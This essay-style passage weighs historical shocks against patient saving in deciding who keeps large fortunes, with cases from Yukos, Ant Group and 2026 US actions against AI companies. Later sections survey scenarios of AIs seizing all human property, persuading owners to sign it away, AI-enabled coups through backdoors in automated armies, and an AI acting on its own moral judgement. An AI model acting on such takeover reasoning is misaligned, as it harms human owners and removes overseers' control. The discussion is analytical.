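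It takes many cases to tell whether survivors were spared because of their traits or by luck. In Raup's figures for fossil animals in western North America, 50 of 117 genera died out at the end of the age of dinosaurs. All 22 dinosaur genera died out, and the odds of that happening by chance are less than one in 100 million. Only 8 of 24 mammal genera died out, but Raup explains that with so few genera, the difference from the overall rate could be luck. Most wars and revolutions affected only a handful of very large owners, so the survivors' traits may look important when they were not.

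Raup's figures also show that catastrophes can be severe without causing most losses. Each of the five great extinctions removed between 75 and 95 percent of species, yet together they account for only about 4 percent of all extinctions in the past 600 million years. An average species lasted about 4 million years, and the great extinctions were nearly 100 million years apart on average, so most species died out long before the next one. For species, only the weak form of the claim holds, because turnover in calm periods was so high.

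But the other 96 percent did not disappear at a steady rate. Raup estimates that an episode that kills 30 percent of species occurs about every 10 million years, and one that kills 10 percent about every million. If species died out independently, even the smaller episodes would almost never happen. The data also have no gap between mass extinctions and ordinary ones, and Raup compares the distinction to the arbitrary wind speed at which a storm becomes a hurricane. *Forty years later*, a more recent review, also concludes that the five largest events are not statistically distinct from the background. A century of human history is similarly hard to divide into nine calm decades and one violent one, because a decade with a banking collapse, a small war and a heavy new tax could go in either group.

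The comparison with species fails in several ways. Rich estates can attract the very shock that destroys their owners, as when William of Normandy attacked England partly to take its land, but animals do not attract asteroids. Owners can also foresee danger and prepare for it, as Ottoman officials did by setting up religious endowments. Families have become rich again after losing everything, whereas an extinct species never returns. A seized estate also usually makes somebody else rich, while an extinct species leaves no property behind.

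### Inequality as a cause of shocks

The hazard calculation also assumes that shocks arrive independently of how wealth is distributed, whereas economists who study revolutions often assume that the two are linked. In the approach Ova takes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the rich give up just enough to make revolt unattractive.

Suppose a country produces 100 units of income, of which the elite receives 60 and everyone else 40. A revolution would destroy half of the income and give the rebels the remaining 50. The elite can prevent it by handing over slightly more than 10 units. If the elite started with 80, it would have to hand over slightly more than 30. If it started with 45, everyone else would already have 55, more than they would get from a revolution, so the elite could keep all 45. In this model, greater inequality leads to more redistribution, and no revolution takes place.

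The threat of violence can therefore cause levelling without removing a single owner, an effect that historians who count only actual revolutions would miss.

Revolutions still happen, and the model can explain them only with extra assumptions. The elite may misjudge how much it must offer to prevent one, or people may refuse an offer that they expect the elite to withdraw once the danger has passed. Ova adds that revolt becomes possible only after a sudden fall in living standards, because the sense of loss fades as people get used to a lower standard. If that sense of loss halves every 1.4 to 3.1 years, as research on happiness suggests, a loss that starts at about seven times the minimum needed for revolt stays above that minimum for roughly four to nine years. On this view, a sudden loss is more dangerous to the rich than inequality that has lasted for generations. Ova notes that the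 revolutions of 1789, 1917, 1979 and 1989 came soon after such falls, but these are famous successes, and the comparison leaves out slumps that no revolution followed.

Ova's paper contains little direct evidence that elites redistribute because they fear revolt. Income inequality before taxes and benefits was almost the same in the United States and Finland in 2019, with Gini coefficients of 0.505 and 0.512. After taxes and benefits, it was 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland. Governments clearly have a wide choice in how much they redistribute, but Finland's larger transfers could come from its unions, its voting system or its voters' preferences as easily as from its elite's fear of an uprising.

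If shocks depend on inequality, a society's exit rates in calm periods and during shocks are linked. An elite that lets newcomers in might face less anger and fewer revolutions, while one that shuts them out might have less turnover in calm periods but a greater risk of disaster. The South before the Civil War fits part of this description. Its richest families were among the most secure in the country in the 1850s, and slavery was central to both their wealth and the war that ruined them. However, the war did not begin as a revolt of the poor, but followed the secession of the planters' own states to protect slavery.

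## What governments have done to owners of technology fortunes

A government can displace a very rich owner in peacetime and leave most other owners alone. In 2003 Russian prosecutors arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, and over the next four years the state broke up his oil company, Yukos. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted Ant Group's share sale, the largest ever planned, and its founder, Jack Ma, later gave up control of the company. American measures against AI companies have been much milder, and by early December 2026 none had taken a company from its owners.

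A government can restrict how a company uses an asset, such as by forbidding it to sell a product to foreigners. It can take part of the company's income or shares. Without taking any shares, it can also take command, the power to decide what the company does, which matters most for control of AI. As with founders on the *Forbes* list, an owner can lose either wealth or command without losing the other.

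### Yukos

Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank bought 78 percent of the oil company Yukos in 1995 for about $310 million, in auctions that favoured bankers with friends in the government. By 2003 Yukos produced about a fifth of Russia's oil, and Khodorkovsky was funding opposition parties and negotiating to sell a large stake to an American oil company. That October, armed officers arrested him aboard his plane at a Siberian airport, and prosecutors charged him with fraud and tax evasion.

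The Russian state used tax claims to take Yukos. Yukos had sold its oil through trading companies in low-tax regions of Russia. The tax ministry treated these companies as shams and billed Yukos for the avoided tax and penalties, a total that eventually exceeded $24 billion. Courts froze Yukos's assets, so it could not freely sell them to pay. In December 2004 the government auctioned the subsidiary that pumped about 60 percent of Yukos's oil. An unknown company bought it for $9.4 billion, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that company within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Rosneft acquired most of what remained.

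Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison and lost both ownership and control of Yukos. He kept enough money abroad to finance opposition groups from exile. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded the former majority shareholders $50 billion, which Russia has not paid. The tribunal found that Russia had used the tax bills to bankrupt Yukos and transfer its assets to the state, which amounted to expropriation. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights had found some of the penalties unlawful and the enforcement disproportionate, but had not accepted that Russia misused the law to destroy the company. Even on that narrower view, the shareholders lost far more than a fair tax bill would have cost them.

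Roman Abramovich, another oil owner from the same auctions, did much better. His company, Sibneft, had also used low-tax regions, but he stayed on good terms with the Kremlin. In 2005 the state gas company Gazprom paid $13 billion for nearly three-quarters of Sibneft. Both companies ended up mostly in state hands, but Abramovich left with a fortune. Two owners are too few to prove a rule, but the contrast is what one would expect if the state targeted owners by political allegiance, and skill at running an oil company would not explain it.

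### Ant Group

Jack Ma's case shows how an owner can lose control of a company and stay very rich. Ma, the co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba, also controlled Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay and arranges loans for hundreds of millions of people. In November 2020 Ant was about to raise about $34 billion by selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, at a valuation of more than $310 billion. Two days before trading was to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, and Ant then halted the Hong Kong listing. Ten days before the suspension, Ma had given a speech that compared China's banks to pawnshops and criticised their regulators.

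The exchange cited a regulatory change that might leave Ant unable to meet the listing conditions. The day before, regulators had published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of any loan made jointly with a bank. Ant's own books held only about 2 percent of the loans it arranged. Regulators had good reason to worry, because Ant earned fees on loans while banks carried nearly all the risk, but the timing suggests that the speech mattered too.

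Ant then reorganised under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 it announced that Ma's share of the votes would fall from just over 50 percent to about 6 percent. He had controlled the company through agreements with other shareholders. Under the new arrangement, ten people, including Ma, would vote separately. Ant presented this as an improvement in governance, and no regulator published an order requiring it, so the evidence that the state forced Ma to give up control is circumstantial.

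The change did not affect anyone's economic interest in Ant, and the state did not take Ma's shares, but their value fell. In July 2023 Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, 75 percent less than in 2020. At those valuations, a 10 percent stake would have dropped from about $31 billion to $8 billion. Ma also kept his stake in Alibaba and was still one of China's richest people. A rich list would therefore not show the most important change, his loss of control over Ant.

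### The order to withdraw Anthropic's models

The American government's strongest action against an AI owner restricted the use of a product. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

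Officials feared that someone could "jailbreak" Fable, meaning bypass the safeguards that prevent misuse. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen demonstrated had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other companies' public models could find them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

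The legal basis was weak. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department used a confidential letter, a way of notifying a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. One rule it cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the order applied to all foreigners. The essay also questions whether using a model counts as an export at all. Export rules cover the release of technology such as source code, but customers who use Fable never see its code or its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The government could answer that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its replies. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

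Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, after less than three weeks offline. The company, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, had kept its model weights and its shares throughout. But Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that it promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release and to assign research teams to the government's priorities. Bove also mentions the risk that officials could turn the models off again, which could trouble investors as Anthropic prepared to go public. The limits on Anthropic's control over its future models may last much longer than the shutdown did.

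Critics disagreed about whether the government had singled out Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In June, an essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had celebrated the order. The government also put pressure on OpenAI, though it treated Anthropic more harshly. OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June at the government's request, and officials approved a broad release on about 8 July.

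### A licence in all but name

Ten days before the order, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order that created a voluntary system for reviewing new models and said that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing. Analysts with different politics concluded that the government had introduced licensing anyway. R Street, a free-market think tank, said the action against Fable amounted to the licensing regime that the executive order had disclaimed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that companies could hardly treat the reviews as voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic. It also accepts that another administration might have restricted the same models for legitimate reasons.

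The White House finished the framework in August but did not publish it, so the details are hard to judge. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives an outline based on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework applies to advanced closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, if they pose national security risks. Officials get 30 days to review a model before release, during which even the developer's own employees have limited access to it. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt.

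In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, or whether companies could share their models with other governments. These gaps matter for turnover. A 30-day wait that applies equally to every closed model would barely change the order of the companies, but if officials can decide case by case, a company's standing with the White House could determine who releases first. The Center for American Progress has no evidence that this has happened, but gives the hypothetical example of a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested.

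### A ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently restrict the use of artificial superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A court might well apply it to models that companies already have.

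The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company.

An owner who complied would keep the company, its computers and its permitted products, but could not build the most valuable product. That could reduce a fortune far more than a tax would, since investors price AI companies largely on what they expect them to build. The pause would also protect whoever was ahead when it began from being overtaken by American rivals, but foreign competitors could continue unless other countries agreed to a similar ban.

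*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill had not become law by early December.

### Public stakes in chip and AI companies

In August 2025 the U.S. government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants that Congress had set aside for chipmakers but Intel had not yet received, so the company exchanged stock for money it had expected to get without giving up shares. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. The deal left existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company, but its managers stayed in control.

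That same month Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips, agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences. The arrangement reduced the companies' income but did not change who owned them. If a company had $100 of sales and $50 of costs, the government would take $15 of its $50 profit, or 30 percent. The companies accepted because they could not make the sales without licences.

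Proposals for stakes in AI developers followed in 2026. Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, described unfinished negotiations with OpenAI in June. Trump said publicly that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI would donate its shares to a public fund, while Anthropic was not taking part. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reported that by July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that every leading AI company contribute 5 percent of its equity. That would cost the owners billions of dollars but hardly affect their control, since a founder with 20 percent of the votes would still have 19 percent.

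Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on them, payable in their own shares. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations so that the public received a direct stake in those operations.

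The fund would change who controls the companies as well as who owns them. A founder with 60 percent of the votes would keep 30 percent, and the fund would hold 50 percent. A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders also called for the government to have as many board members as the other owners, in remarks quoted in Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to take 50% stake in AI companies*. With half of the votes and half of the board, the government could block a decision but could not make one alone.

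Germany's 1952 levy also took half, but owners who paid in instalments could keep all their votes. Sanders's tax would take the voting shares at once. It would also apply to only one industry, so AI owners would fall behind equally rich people in banking or retail. Relative to those people, losing half would cancel about 35 years of the 2-point growth advantage used in earlier examples.

### California's billionaire tax

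California usually votes for Democrats, but in November 2026 its voters rejected a much smaller tax, by 52.8 to 47.2 percent in the count reported on 9 November. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on Californians worth more than $1 billion. It would have covered most kinds of wealth, including ownership in companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). Its sponsor, a union of healthcare workers, expected it to raise $100 billion, mainly for healthcare.

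The tax would probably have displaced very few owners. Losing 5 percent once would cancel only about two and a half years of the same 2-point growth advantage. Some founders might have had to sell shares to pay the tax, but few would have lost control of their companies as a result.

Billionaires nevertheless spent $378 million to defeat the tax, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax* (Hwang, 2026). That is less than 0.4 percent of what the union expected the tax to raise, so the campaign was cheap for them if it changed the result. It may not have, because Governor Gavin Newsom and several groups allied with his party also opposed the tax, and opponents warned that billionaires would leave the state and take their income tax payments with them.

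The attempt to pass a billionaire tax left rich Californians better protected than before. Voters narrowly approved a rival measure, Proposition 42, which bars the state from introducing new taxes on financial assets. Lawmakers cannot override it, but voters could repeal it. The union plans to try again in 2028. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) also reports that voters in Washington and Colorado supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million in the same election. Many voters were evidently willing to tax high incomes, but such taxes do little to change who owns or runs a company.

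### Which of these cases count as expropriation

The table sorts the cases by what the owner lost or would lose.

| Loss to the owner | Carried out | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an asset | Anthropic's two models, for less than three weeks | Ban on superintelligence |
| Income | Nvidia's and AMD's payments on sales in China | – |
| Ownership | Yukos; a tenth of Intel, in return for payment | 5 percent stakes; Sanders's fund; California's tax (rejected) |
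| Command | Yukos; Ant Group | Sanders's fund |

Only Yukos clearly fits the definition of expropriation. Ma lost voting power, but the state did not acquire his shares. Intel received money for its shares, though on terms it might have refused if the government had not controlled its grants. OpenAI's donation would be a gift if the company were free to refuse, but that is doubtful because the same government decides whether it can release its next model.

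A ban is harder to classify because it can destroy most of a property's value without transferring anything to the state. The United States Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but courts have often held that a ban on a harmful activity is not a taking. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court ruled that Kansas did not have to compensate a brewer when it outlawed making alcohol, even though his brewery had lost most of its value. If Congress banned superintelligence, an AI company could expect the government to make a similar argument, though an order to destroy an existing system would give the company a stronger case than the brewer had.

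Sanders's fund would fit the definition most closely, since the government would take shares without paying for them. But it would take them through a tax passed by an elected legislature, so if the fund counts as expropriation, Germany's 1952 law and, on a smaller scale, Proposition 40 would too.

These cases cannot show how often governments remove technology owners, because Khodorkovsky and Ma are famous for what happened to them. Founders also regularly lose command of their companies without state involvement. In a study of 212 American start-ups from around 2000, the business scholar Noam Wasserman found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their company was three years old. Most of those companies were far smaller than Ant or Anthropic, and a founder who holds a majority of the votes is much harder to remove. But it can happen at large AI companies too.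 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later, after nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave.

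## Whether shocks would decide who keeps control of AI

Yukos, Ant and Anthropic all operated in economies that depended on human work. If machines eventually do nearly all work, the owners of the machines will receive nearly all income, and a lead in ownership could last much longer than in the past. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think that ownership would then depend largely on how patient people were. They discuss wars and revolutions mainly as events that may stop happening.

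### Why full automation would favour the patient

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In Piketty's account, large fortunes grow faster than the economy until a war or a spendthrift heir shrinks them. Trammell and Patel reply that accumulation has usually limited itself, because machines need people to run them. As capital accumulates, fewer workers are available to run each extra machine, so returns fall and wages rise.

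Suppose owners hold 100 units of capital and earn 10 percent on it, for an income of 10. If they double their capital, their income falls to 8 if the return drops to 4 percent, but rises to 16 if the return drops only to 8 percent. Trammell and Patel think economies have mostly resembled the first case. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States.

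Once machines can do every job, adding more machines remains useful however many there already are, and the share of income going to their owners rises towards 100 percent. Income then becomes about as unequal as the ownership of productive capital. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the bottom half own 1 percent. People whose main asset is a house would gain little, because houses contribute almost nothing to the production of robots, computers or energy.

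Differences in saving would also matter much sooner. Suppose two owners earn the same return, but one reinvests 90 percent of it and the other 80 percent. At a return of 5 percent a year, the first owner's fortune takes about 145 years to double relative to the second's. At 100 percent a year, a rate Trammell and Patel use in one example, it takes about 13 years.

New companies have been the main peaceful threat to old fortunes. Founders and early employees own much of a company while it grows fastest, so some of the largest new fortunes go to people who were not already rich. Trammell and Patel expect this "wealth churn" to end when AI systems do the founders' work, because the systems' owners would keep the profits. Some of the best investments would also remain open only to very large investors. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has already risen from 8 percent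 in 2000 to 19 percent.

Skill at investing would matter less, because anyone with the same budget could buy the same AI advice. Willingness to take risks would still matter. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, nearly all wealth would eventually go to people who sized their bets roughly by the Kelly rule. They conclude that wealth would end up with those who start richest, save most, take the right amount of risk, and can commit their heirs to do the same. Trusts already limit what heirs can spend, and AI trustees might enforce these limits more strictly.

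Selection for high reinvestment would only partly determine who owns the most. Even at an annual return of 100 percent, an owner who reinvests 90 percent would need about 85 years to catch up with one who reinvests 80 percent but starts with a hundred times as much. Whatever made people rich before automation, whether thrift, luck or a confiscation shortly beforehand, would therefore still matter decades later.

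The argument also assumes that nobody takes the wealth away. Trammell and Patel hold taxes constant and rule out shocks while they analyse the effects of saving. They write that shocks "could disappear" if AI helps to lock in a more stable world, but they do not argue that AI will do this. They also advise investors to favour capital that can be moved, in case a shock or a tax hits the country where it is.

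### Whether ownership would hold

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises but thinks the premises describe a world that could not last. They require humans to remain the main owners of capital, make sound decisions among minds far more capable than their own, and live under an authority that respects private property without limit. If voters stayed in charge, Mowshowitz expects they would tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. If voters lost control, whoever took it, most likely the AIs, would decide what happened to property.

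The title of the online essay *on owning galaxies* refers to the idea that shares in AI companies might one day buy galaxies. The essay argues that property has always depended on force, and that the Aztecs lost their gold because Spain was stronger. It adds that a chief executive who commanded a superintelligent AI would have little reason to resign because the board had a legal right to demand it. Even a benevolent AI might see no point in preserving whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it took charge. The blogger Scott Alexander considers that last possibility in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* but is not optimistic about it, because companies would have to let an AI follow its own moral judgement.

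Owners could also lose their wealth without violence. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a contribution to the same debate, imagines some French nobles losing their fortunes to others who had made the kingdom's laws and finances too complicated for them to follow. Humans might be in the same position among AIs. The researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, argues that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, that AIs would understand these new kinds better than people do, and that the human share of capital could fall to roughly zero.

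Something similar could happen between companies. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, a study of worst-case outcomes, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) explains that a firm that has cut its staff and rebuilt its operations around an AI system cannot easily go back. The supplier could then raise its price and take most of the firm's profit. On a rich list, such losses would look like ordinary competition and would support neither the claim about violence nor the claim that patient savers win.

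### Why AIs might respect human property

In an essay on his website, Patel also suggests why AIs might leave human owners alone. He compares the relationship to the one between American workers and pensioners. Workers with six-figure salaries give up about a fifth of their income to support old people, most of whom they have never met, because paying is easier than breaking the law or emigrating. AIs might tolerate human owners for the same reason, as long as the cost stayed moderate.

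Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, makes a more detailed argument. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, proposes that AIs should be able to earn wages and own property, which would give them a stake in the legal system. His main example is Alaska, whose property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could change the constitution, defeat Alaska in a war and divide its wealth, but everyone would then wonder who was next, and people would stop investing. An AI that helped to rob humans would have the same worry, since newer AIs might one day make it obsolete and leave it living off its savings. (The related proposal that *ai rights for human safety* discusses relies on gains from trade. Assadi's works even if humans have nothing to sell.)

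Assadi's historical evidence is mostly about total confiscation. Russian industrial output fell by about 80 percent after the Bolsheviks seized almost all land and factories, though there was also a civil war. But many rulers have robbed one group and protected the rest. German industry kept running while the Nazi state and private looters dispossessed Jewish owners, and England kept its courts after the Normans took the nobles' land. Other owners may feel quite safe if it is clear enough who the victims will be.

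In *48*, an episode of the AXRP podcast with Assadi as guest, Filan (2026) suggested that AIs might draw such a line by taking property from owners who contribute nothing and leaving productive ones alone. Assadi replied that any AI that expected to become useless would have a reason to oppose this rule. Filan found continued progress plausible, but pointed out that the most capable AIs might never fear becoming obsolete. They could also run more copies of themselves on their victims' computers, which would make conquest more tempting than it is for humans. Assadi thought that weaker AIs might strike in response, or destroy their computers before anyone could take them.

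One theft could also lead to others. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of trying to expropriate humans. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one would try is 39 percent. Assadi answered that the others might police such attempts to protect the whole system.

Assadi accepts that his proposal would fail against a single AI that suddenly outclassed everyone else, because it would need no trading partners. In January 2026 he put the chance of a runaway improvement in software at 5 to 10 percent. He also told Filan that he expects wars, revolutions and some expropriation to continue, and that AIs will eventually control most property because they will earn more and invest their earnings. Even in this hopeful version, human owners would keep their property but would no longer be the richest.

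### Revolts and coups

Revolutions often succeed because soldiers change sides or refuse to shoot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government cannot treat its people too badly while its soldiers and police come from among them. Robots doing the same jobs would have no such ties to the population. AI surveillance could also help governments stop protests before they spread. Carvalho cites research on China, where local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and succeeded in reducing it.

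Trammell and Patel think ordinary people might keep some power even if nobody needed their work, because they could still threaten destruction, for example with engineered viruses. Kulveit replies that such weapons would mostly harm humans, leave a state that ran on machines intact, and give that state a reason to want fewer people living freely.

Successful revolts would probably become rarer once machines had replaced soldiers, and the rich would have less reason to share. In the earlier example, the elite had to give up about 10 units of income because a revolution would have left the rebels with 50. If a revolt had only a one-in-ten chance of success, the rebels would end up with about 5 units on average, far less than the 40 they already had, so the elite would not need to give up anything to prevent one.

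Automation could make coups easier. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a traditional coup needs many conspirators, but a small group with highly advanced AI might manage without them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how plotters could take over an automated army through backdoors, cyberattacks or secret instructions from insiders.

Alexander, in a reply to *on owning galaxies*, argues that a coup from inside an AI company would be harder than it sounds. The chief executive would have to replace the staff who shape the AI's behaviour with loyal, extremely skilled people. The new staff would then need months to change the company's main models without anyone alerting the government. Another commenter answered that the plotters would need to win over only a few people. Alexander agrees that a group of business and government leaders might take control,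 but he thinks they could well preserve money and private property, since many of them would be rich. Shareholders would then keep their wealth without having control.

OpenAI's staff brought Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave. If AIs did most of their work, that threat would matter little. Coups may therefore be most likely during the transition, when a few people can command a great deal of automated power but nobody has fully tested the safeguards. The first group to succeed could use the same AIs to prevent another coup.

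### War over data centres and chip plants

A war could badly hurt AI owners because the industry depends on a few sites. Factories in Taiwan, for example, make most of the world's most advanced chips. The speed of automated growth could also give governments a reason to attack early. Trammell and Patel suggest that the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten it militarily. Rivals who expected this might act first, as rival powers have done with buffer states. Nuclear weapons would still discourage an open attack on a major power, so sabotage may be more likely than invasion.

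Conquest would be less rewarding than it was when land was the main form of wealth. Assadi told Filan that computers are much easier to break than land, so defenders could leave an invader with nothing worth taking. Filan expected owners to protect valuable computers better, and the two agreed the question was open.

The loss would also depend on what the attackers destroyed. Trammell and Patel cite a figure that AI chips lose about 30 percent of their value each year. At that rate, a data centre's chips would lose about five-sixths of their value within five years even without an attack. Destroying a chip plant could do more lasting damage, because owners everywhere would struggle to replace their ageing machines. Model weights survive as long as one copy does. Companies with computers and copies of their model weights in several countries would fare best, whether or not they had been the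 best at growing.

### Seizure at home and flight abroad

A state might take control of its own AI companies long before any war. Carvalho expects governments to finance the leading companies, protect them from spies, exempt them from regulations and choose which ones succeed, until the boundary between company and state disappears. He notes that governments nationalised or took charge of factories during major wars because they needed the output. AI also has military uses in peacetime. Officials might take command of the companies but leave the shares in private hands, as some of the government actions described above suggest.

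Automation could also make seizure less disruptive. After 1917 the Bolsheviks had to keep many of the old engineers and managers, but a state that took over a fully automated company would get its AI workforce as well. Trammell and Patel add that AI entrepreneurs could compete with one another even if the state owned all of them, so public ownership would not require central planning. If they are right, governments would have less reason to fear that confiscation would ruin production, the main deterrent in Assadi's argument.

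AI companies might become strong enough to resist seizure. Carvalho suggests that the AI industry could punish firms, or even whole countries, by cutting off systems they had come to depend on. A government that wanted to seize a company would then have to do so before the company gained that much power, which is another reason to expect seizures during the transition.

Owners could also try to leave. Machines that need no workers can operate almost anywhere, including in international waters and in space. Investors do not have to move their existing machines, because they can build new ones elsewhere. In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If the investor puts all new capital in the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at a return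 of 5 percent, or within a year at 100 percent.

Moving wealth abroad protects owners better from a tax than from a sudden seizure, because a government can still take whatever remains within its borders. Mowshowitz points out that powerful states can also restrict the movement of capital and put pressure on weaker states. Wealth kept abroad would help a family recover only if it was held somewhere safe.

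Foreign investment could itself provoke a seizure. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) presents a model in which foreign owners who reinvest untaxed profits from automation end up with nearly 70 percent of a country's capital. A government that watched this happen might well nationalise their property, as Mexico did with its oil industry in 1938.

### Seizure by AI systems

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that sufficiently capable AI might disregard human property rights and take all physical capital. The paper sets this case aside because no human policy on taxes or benefits would matter afterwards.

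Almost everything that protected owners in the past would fail if AIs seized everything humans own. Having many separate owners would not help, because they would all lose their property at once. After the Russian revolution, the Nobels could still sell part of their oil company to an American buyer, but in this case humans would have no outsiders to sell to.

There is no historical rate for an event of this kind. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. These are personal guesses, and several of the critics mentioned above would presumably put the risk much higher. A seizure might not involve force. *on owning galaxies* suggests that a far more intelligent AI could persuade people to sign away their property in legally binding contracts.

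### Whether families could recover

After earlier shocks, families often recovered through work, schooling and marriage. In an automated economy, work and schooling would do little to rebuild a fortune. Trammell and Patel expect children's wealth to depend only on how much their parents had and how much of it they handed over, and no longer on the knowledge and culture their parents passed on. They conclude that heirs could essentially never recover a squandered fortune. The same would presumably be true of one confiscated by a government.

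Family connections might still be useful, because marrying into a rich family or having friends in government does not depend on wages. This may be how some of the southern planters' sons recovered. An owner who had lost nine-tenths of a fortune could also reinvest the rest. But if everyone saved and earned returns at the same rates, that owner's wealth relative to other owners' would stay at a tenth of what it had been. Shocks could therefore have more influence on who is rich even if they became much rarer, because their effects would no longer fade over a few generations.

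### A dangerous transition and a settled order

The balance between shocks and selection will probably change over time. During the transition, governments still rely on human soldiers and officials, companies compete for the lead, and nobody knows which safeguards will work. The table gives a rough judgement of each risk during the transition and in a later period, assuming humans keep control of the machines.

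| Shock | During the transition | In a settled order |
|---|---|---|
| Popular revolt | Possible while armies need people | Very unlikely to succeed |
| Coup by insiders | Likelier than today | Rare if the rulers' control is secure |
| War over chips and data centres | Likelier, especially if one country pulls ahead | Rare under a single dominant power |
| Seizure by the home state | Likelier than today | Rare if owners and rulers are the same people |
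| Flight of capital | Easier as machines need fewer workers | Little use if one authority rules everywhere |

Suppose each leading owner has a 5 percent chance of losing everything in each year of a twenty-year transition, and the yearly risk then falls to 0.01 percent. Only 36 percent of owners would get through the transition, but about 90 percent of those would survive the next thousand years. An owner whose fortune grew 2 percentage points a year faster than a rival's would be only 1.5 times as rich after twenty years. Another five centuries of the same growth gap, without a shock, would multiply the ratio of their fortunes by about 22,000.

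At these rates, which are only illustrative, shocks would mostly determine which owners reached the settled period, and saving would determine how they ranked later. Whether very patient owners survived would depend heavily on how many owners there were at the start. With twenty owners facing independent risks, about seven would survive, probably including some very patient ones. With five, about two would survive, and the most patient of the five would probably not be among them.

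Even after a long peace on Earth, shocks could return if nothing prevented conquest in space. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers a civilisation that has spread across many galaxies. If one group conquered another's galaxy, the neighbours might not find out for millions of years, so no central authority could punish the attack in time. The essay discusses superintelligent surveillance as a way to prevent such conquests.

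### Spreading ownership without a shock

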